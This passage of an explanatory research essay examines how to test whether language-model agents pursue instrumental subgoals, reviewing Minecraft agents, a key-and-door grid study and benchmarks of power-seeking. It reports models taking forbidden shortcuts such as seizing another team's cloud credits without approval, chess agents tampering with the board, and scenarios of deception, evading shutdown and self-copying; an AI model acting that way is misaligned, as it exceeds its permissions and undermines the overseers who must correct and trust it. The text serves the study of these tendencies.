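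## Does the gathering change when the goal changes?

To test whether an agent gathers materials because its goal requires them, an experimenter has to keep the recipes fixed and change the goal. Altering the recipes tests whether the agent updates its beliefs about the game, but an agent could learn every new recipe and still collect the same materials in every run.

### Several goals in one world

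The experiment needs copies of one world with the same rules, an agent that always starts with nothing, and several goals with different prerequisites. At least one goal should require no items, such as walking to a place 500 blocks away. The experimenter runs each goal with two prompts. One states only the goal, and the other also asks for rare resources, as Voyager's does.

Suppose that the goal takes nᵢ units of raw material i and the agent gathers aᵢ units. The share of its gathering that falls inside the prerequisite set is

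share = Σ min(aᵢ, nᵢ) / Σ aᵢ

and everything else is surplus. The table applies this to an agent that gathers 3 logs, 11 cobblestone, 3 raw iron and 1 coal in every run, whatever its goal.

| Goal | Raw materials it takes | Share inside the set | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 3 logs, 11 cobblestone, 3 raw iron, 1 coal | 18 of 18 (100%) | Nothing |
| Bed | 2 logs, 3 wool | 2 of 18 (11%) | 3 wool |
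| Reach a place 500 blocks away | None | 0 of 18 (0%) | Nothing |

The bed and walk runs show that the agent ignores its goal, but the pickaxe run alone would look like perfect planning. An agent that reasons from its goal would score close to 100% for the pickaxe and the bed. It might gather nothing for the walk, so the experimenter should count surplus items there instead of calculating a share.

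Inventories also include things that an agent picks up by accident, such as cobblestone from tunnelling down to iron ore. The experimenter should therefore record which items the agent proposes to gather as well as what it holds at the end. Running a simple planning program on the same goals would show how much surplus comes from digging alone.

### Why an agent might gather too much

An agent may gather more than its goal requires because it habitually follows guides or because it was prompted to seek rare resources. It may also be keeping a sensible reserve, since a player who expects to keep playing has good reason to carry spare wood and food.

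Changing the goal doesn't fully separate these readings, so the experiment needs two further changes.

| Change to the experiment | Habit from guides | Obedience to the prompt | Reserve for later needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different goal | Same surplus | Same surplus, as long as the prompt asks for it | Surplus changes if the new goal carries different risks |
| No request for rare resources | Same surplus | No surplus | Same surplus |
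| The run ends when the agent reaches its goal | Same surplus | Same surplus | Only what might help with this goal |

The last change matters because guides also recommend keeping a reserve, so an agent could collect the same items out of habit or foresight. If the agent knows the run is about to end and still stops to collect more wood, it can't be saving that wood for a later task.

### Three villages with different aims

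No published study seems to have run this whole design in Minecraft. Wang and colleagues gave Voyager four set goals and reported how quickly it reached each one, but not what else it gathered along the way.

In some other agents, the prompt ties gathering to the goal. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a target item and some facts about it, and told it to fill in a form listing the materials and tool the item requires. If several tools would work, the model had to name only the most basic one. The list therefore changes with the target, and the prompt discourages gathering better tools than the item requires. Different inventories for different targets would show that the model can fill in the form, but not that it would limit its gathering this way without one.

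The closest experiment is *Project Sid*, from the company Altera (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), which put groups of 30 language-model agents in a Minecraft village for 20 minutes. All the agents had the same personality, an empty inventory and memories of the same places, including a cave with coal, iron and diamond ore. Only the goal differed between villages. Every group had to survive, and one also had to create an efficient village, another a military society and a third an artistic village.

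None of these goals specifies rare resources, although the military one mentions advanced technology and strong defences, which suggest iron. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent chose a subgoal based on the community's goal and a summary of what the others were doing. GPT-4o later used these subgoals to assign each agent a role. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones.

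The community's goal therefore changed what agents said they would do. But Ahn and colleagues don't compare the villages' inventories, so we can't tell whether the military villages gathered more iron. The comparison seems feasible, since another experiment in the same project measured the share of its inventory that each agent paid in tax.

Ahn and colleagues report actions by role. Artists mostly picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds, and fishers made fishing rods and boats. This shows that gathering followed the subgoals agents had set themselves. It is less clear that the agents were reasoning about means and ends. A fisher needs a rod, but an artist might pick flowers to make dye or just because flowers and art often appear together in writing.

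In one printed example, an agent's subgoal is to gather wood, stone and iron so that the village can build and upgrade its structures, although the prompt had told every agent that it couldn't build. The agent may have expected others to build, since it couldn't have known that they had the same instruction. Or it may have been repeating a familiar reason for collecting these materials.

Ahn and colleagues also tested agents individually, with instructions to explore and gather items. The agents collected an average of 17 different items in 30 minutes. Gathering was itself the goal, and the researchers didn't give these agents a second goal for comparison.

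### A key with no door

A much simpler game provides better evidence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the whole of a grid as text and had it find its way to a goal square. They kept the goal the same but varied whether a key on the grid was useful.

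| Grid | Runs in which the agent picked up the key |
|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way to the goal | 100% |
| There is no door | 17% |
| Two equally short paths lead to the goal, one of them past a useless key | 67% |

Without the door, the agent no longer needed the key to reach its goal, and in most runs it left the key alone. An agent that collected keys purely out of habit would have kept picking them up.

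The remaining 17% can't be explained as a sensible precaution, because the agent could see that there was no door and the run ended at the goal. Some of these pickups may have been accidents, since the agent collects a key automatically when it enters the key's square. But 75% of its moves off the shortest route took it closer to the key. When collecting the key required no detour, the agent took the path with the key about two thirds of the time, though it may have favoured that direction for some other reason.

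Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its prompt. That would be habit in the sense used here. They tested only one small model, so the percentages may not hold for other models. Researchers could run a similar test in Minecraft by placing a few diamonds beside the route of the 500-block walk and recording whether the agent stops for them.

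### Shortcuts that stop being useful

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested more capable models on seven tasks that people might give an AI agent, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent must keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the required approval. Ten models did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs.

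The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs, though the rate varied by condition. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases.

| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

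In the middle two rows, the models had permission to take the shortcut, but they almost never took it when it wouldn't help with the task. So obedience and habit can't explain most of the difference, and the shortcut's usefulness probably does. Telling the models that success was critical didn't change how often they took it.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that this doesn't confirm the thesis that agents with different goals converge on the same subgoals. Their comparison shows that models use a means more often when it serves their current task, but not that they would use the same means across a wide range of final goals.

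### Tests in which the model only describes what it would do

Other tests of instrumental behaviour have less to do with gathering. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers often measure power-seeking as a tendency to escape human control or to win by illegitimate means. In one reported case, agents playing a strong chess program sometimes tampered with the board, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play.

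InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, has 76 written scenarios. A model writes what it would do in each one, and a second model judges whether the reply shows instrumental behaviour. The scenarios cover deception, hacking, self-copying, evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. None of these six categories is specifically about gathering resources.

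Some of the prompts also come close to requesting the behaviour they test for. One describes an AI system organizing a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and asks whether the system would consider subtle approaches, including steps people might not notice. A model that describes such steps may be following the prompt, as Voyager may be following its own when it looks for diamonds.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much the prompt matters by adding a short passage to the end of each scenario. With a passage that encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task, 82% of replies from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model counted as instrumental. With a passage that forbade deception and resistance to shutdown, 3% did. Hoscilowicz doesn't report a neutral version, so we don't know how the model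 would have replied without either passage.

The rate also depends on training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the benchmark on 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in training. The rate was 25% after training on example answers. During a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, the rate peaked early at 46% and fell to 12% by the end.

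Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Exactly how often models proposed doing either is uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of replies at the peak. But the scenarios and their goals were the same throughout, so the goals alone can't determine that rate.

### From a chess robot to convergent goals

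The argument about instrumental drives is older than language-model agents. Omohundro (2008) imagines a robot built only to play chess. He argues that unless its builders design it very carefully, it will resist being turned off and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. A later page on his website, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives some of the reasoning. The robot forms subgoals of acquiring more computing resources to run its algorithms and more money to buy chess books and tutors.

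The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the argument more generally in 2012. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his claim that certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list of these means includes self-preservation, better thinking, better technology and resources.

If this is right, we can predict some of an agent's subgoals without knowing its final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that the agent must be at least minimally rational about means and ends. An agent that recites a guide might not meet this condition, so it matters whether an agent gathers resources by reasoning or by reciting.

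Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines a convergent strategy as something that the best plans for most of many different goals have in common. The changed-goal experiment closely resembles this comparison, but an agent may not follow the best plan, so the experiment has to measure what the agent actually gathers under different goals.

### Whether the origin of the knowledge matters

One view is that we can't learn anything about instrumental drives from an agent that gathers resources by reciting known steps. Human players worked out why iron requires a stone pickaxe, and the people who wrote Voyager's prompt gave it the goal of making discoveries and upgrading its tools, so the language model only had to repeat the steps.

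Ordinary play can't show whether an agent is reasoning or reciting, because it is about as likely to make tools in the usual order either way. To show recitation, researchers would have to find that the agent collects much the same things for different goals. If the prompt explains the gathering instead, the agent should stop gathering when the prompt no longer asks for it. Arghal and colleagues found that the model usually ignored the key once it had no use, which is hard to explain by habit alone.

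The opposing view is that the origin of the knowledge doesn't matter. Most people learn from others that money is useful, and they still use it as a means to their own ends. Similarly, a model that has learned human patterns of means and ends could use them to pursue whatever goal it has. If it mines iron to reach its goal because it remembers that iron leads to better tools, the iron is a means to that goal, even though the model never worked out for itself why iron is useful.

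This view contains two claims that lead to different predictions. When there is no door, an agent that uses a remembered means to serve its goal should leave the key alone, while an agent driven by the remembered pattern itself should go for the key anyway. GPT-OSS-20B mostly left the key alone but occasionally went for it.

The second kind of behaviour could still cause trouble in an agent with access to money or computers. But it isn't an instrumental drive in Omohundro's sense, because acquiring the resources doesn't help the agent achieve anything. Such an agent would also have no particular reason to look for another way to get them when its usual one failed.

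Supporters of this view would have to show that agents gather broadly useful resources without being told to in the prompt, under many different goals, including some that aren't measured in items, and that they stop when those resources have no use. Evidence that agents find new routes when the familiar one is closed would also help. The higher rate of shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked slightly supports this, although more than four fifths of those runs ended without the shortcut.

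Both sides also have to rule out that the agent has memorized a separate routine for each goal. An experimenter could do this by changing the goal and a recipe together and stating the new recipe in the prompt. The agent would then have to combine the goal with the new recipe to gather the right materials.

The convergence thesis concerns what the inventories have in common, so differences between them wouldn't refute it either. Alparslan and colleagues cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that agents with different goals may also pursue different means. Minecraft probably produces both patterns, since many goals start with wood and then require different materials.

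### How much is enough

The amount an agent gathers also matters. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that certain subgoals are useful for many goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. The paper treats it as a much stronger claim that agents would pursue these subgoals far enough to disempower humanity permanently. It points out that most people pursue money to some degree, and that accepting this is far from accepting the claim about disempowerment.

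An agent that cuts three logs for an iron pickaxe and then stops has pursued wood as an instrumental subgoal, but a very limited one. Omohundro's robot is worrying because it doesn't stop. An agent could behave more like the robot by continuing to add to its reserve for ever smaller improvements in its chance of success.

An experimenter could test whether the agent gathers without limit by giving it the same goal with time limits of ten minutes and one hour, and no reward for finishing early. If the agent gathers what it needs and a modest reserve, its inventory should be about the same size under both time limits. If it gathers without limit, the extra 50 minutes should produce a much larger surplus.
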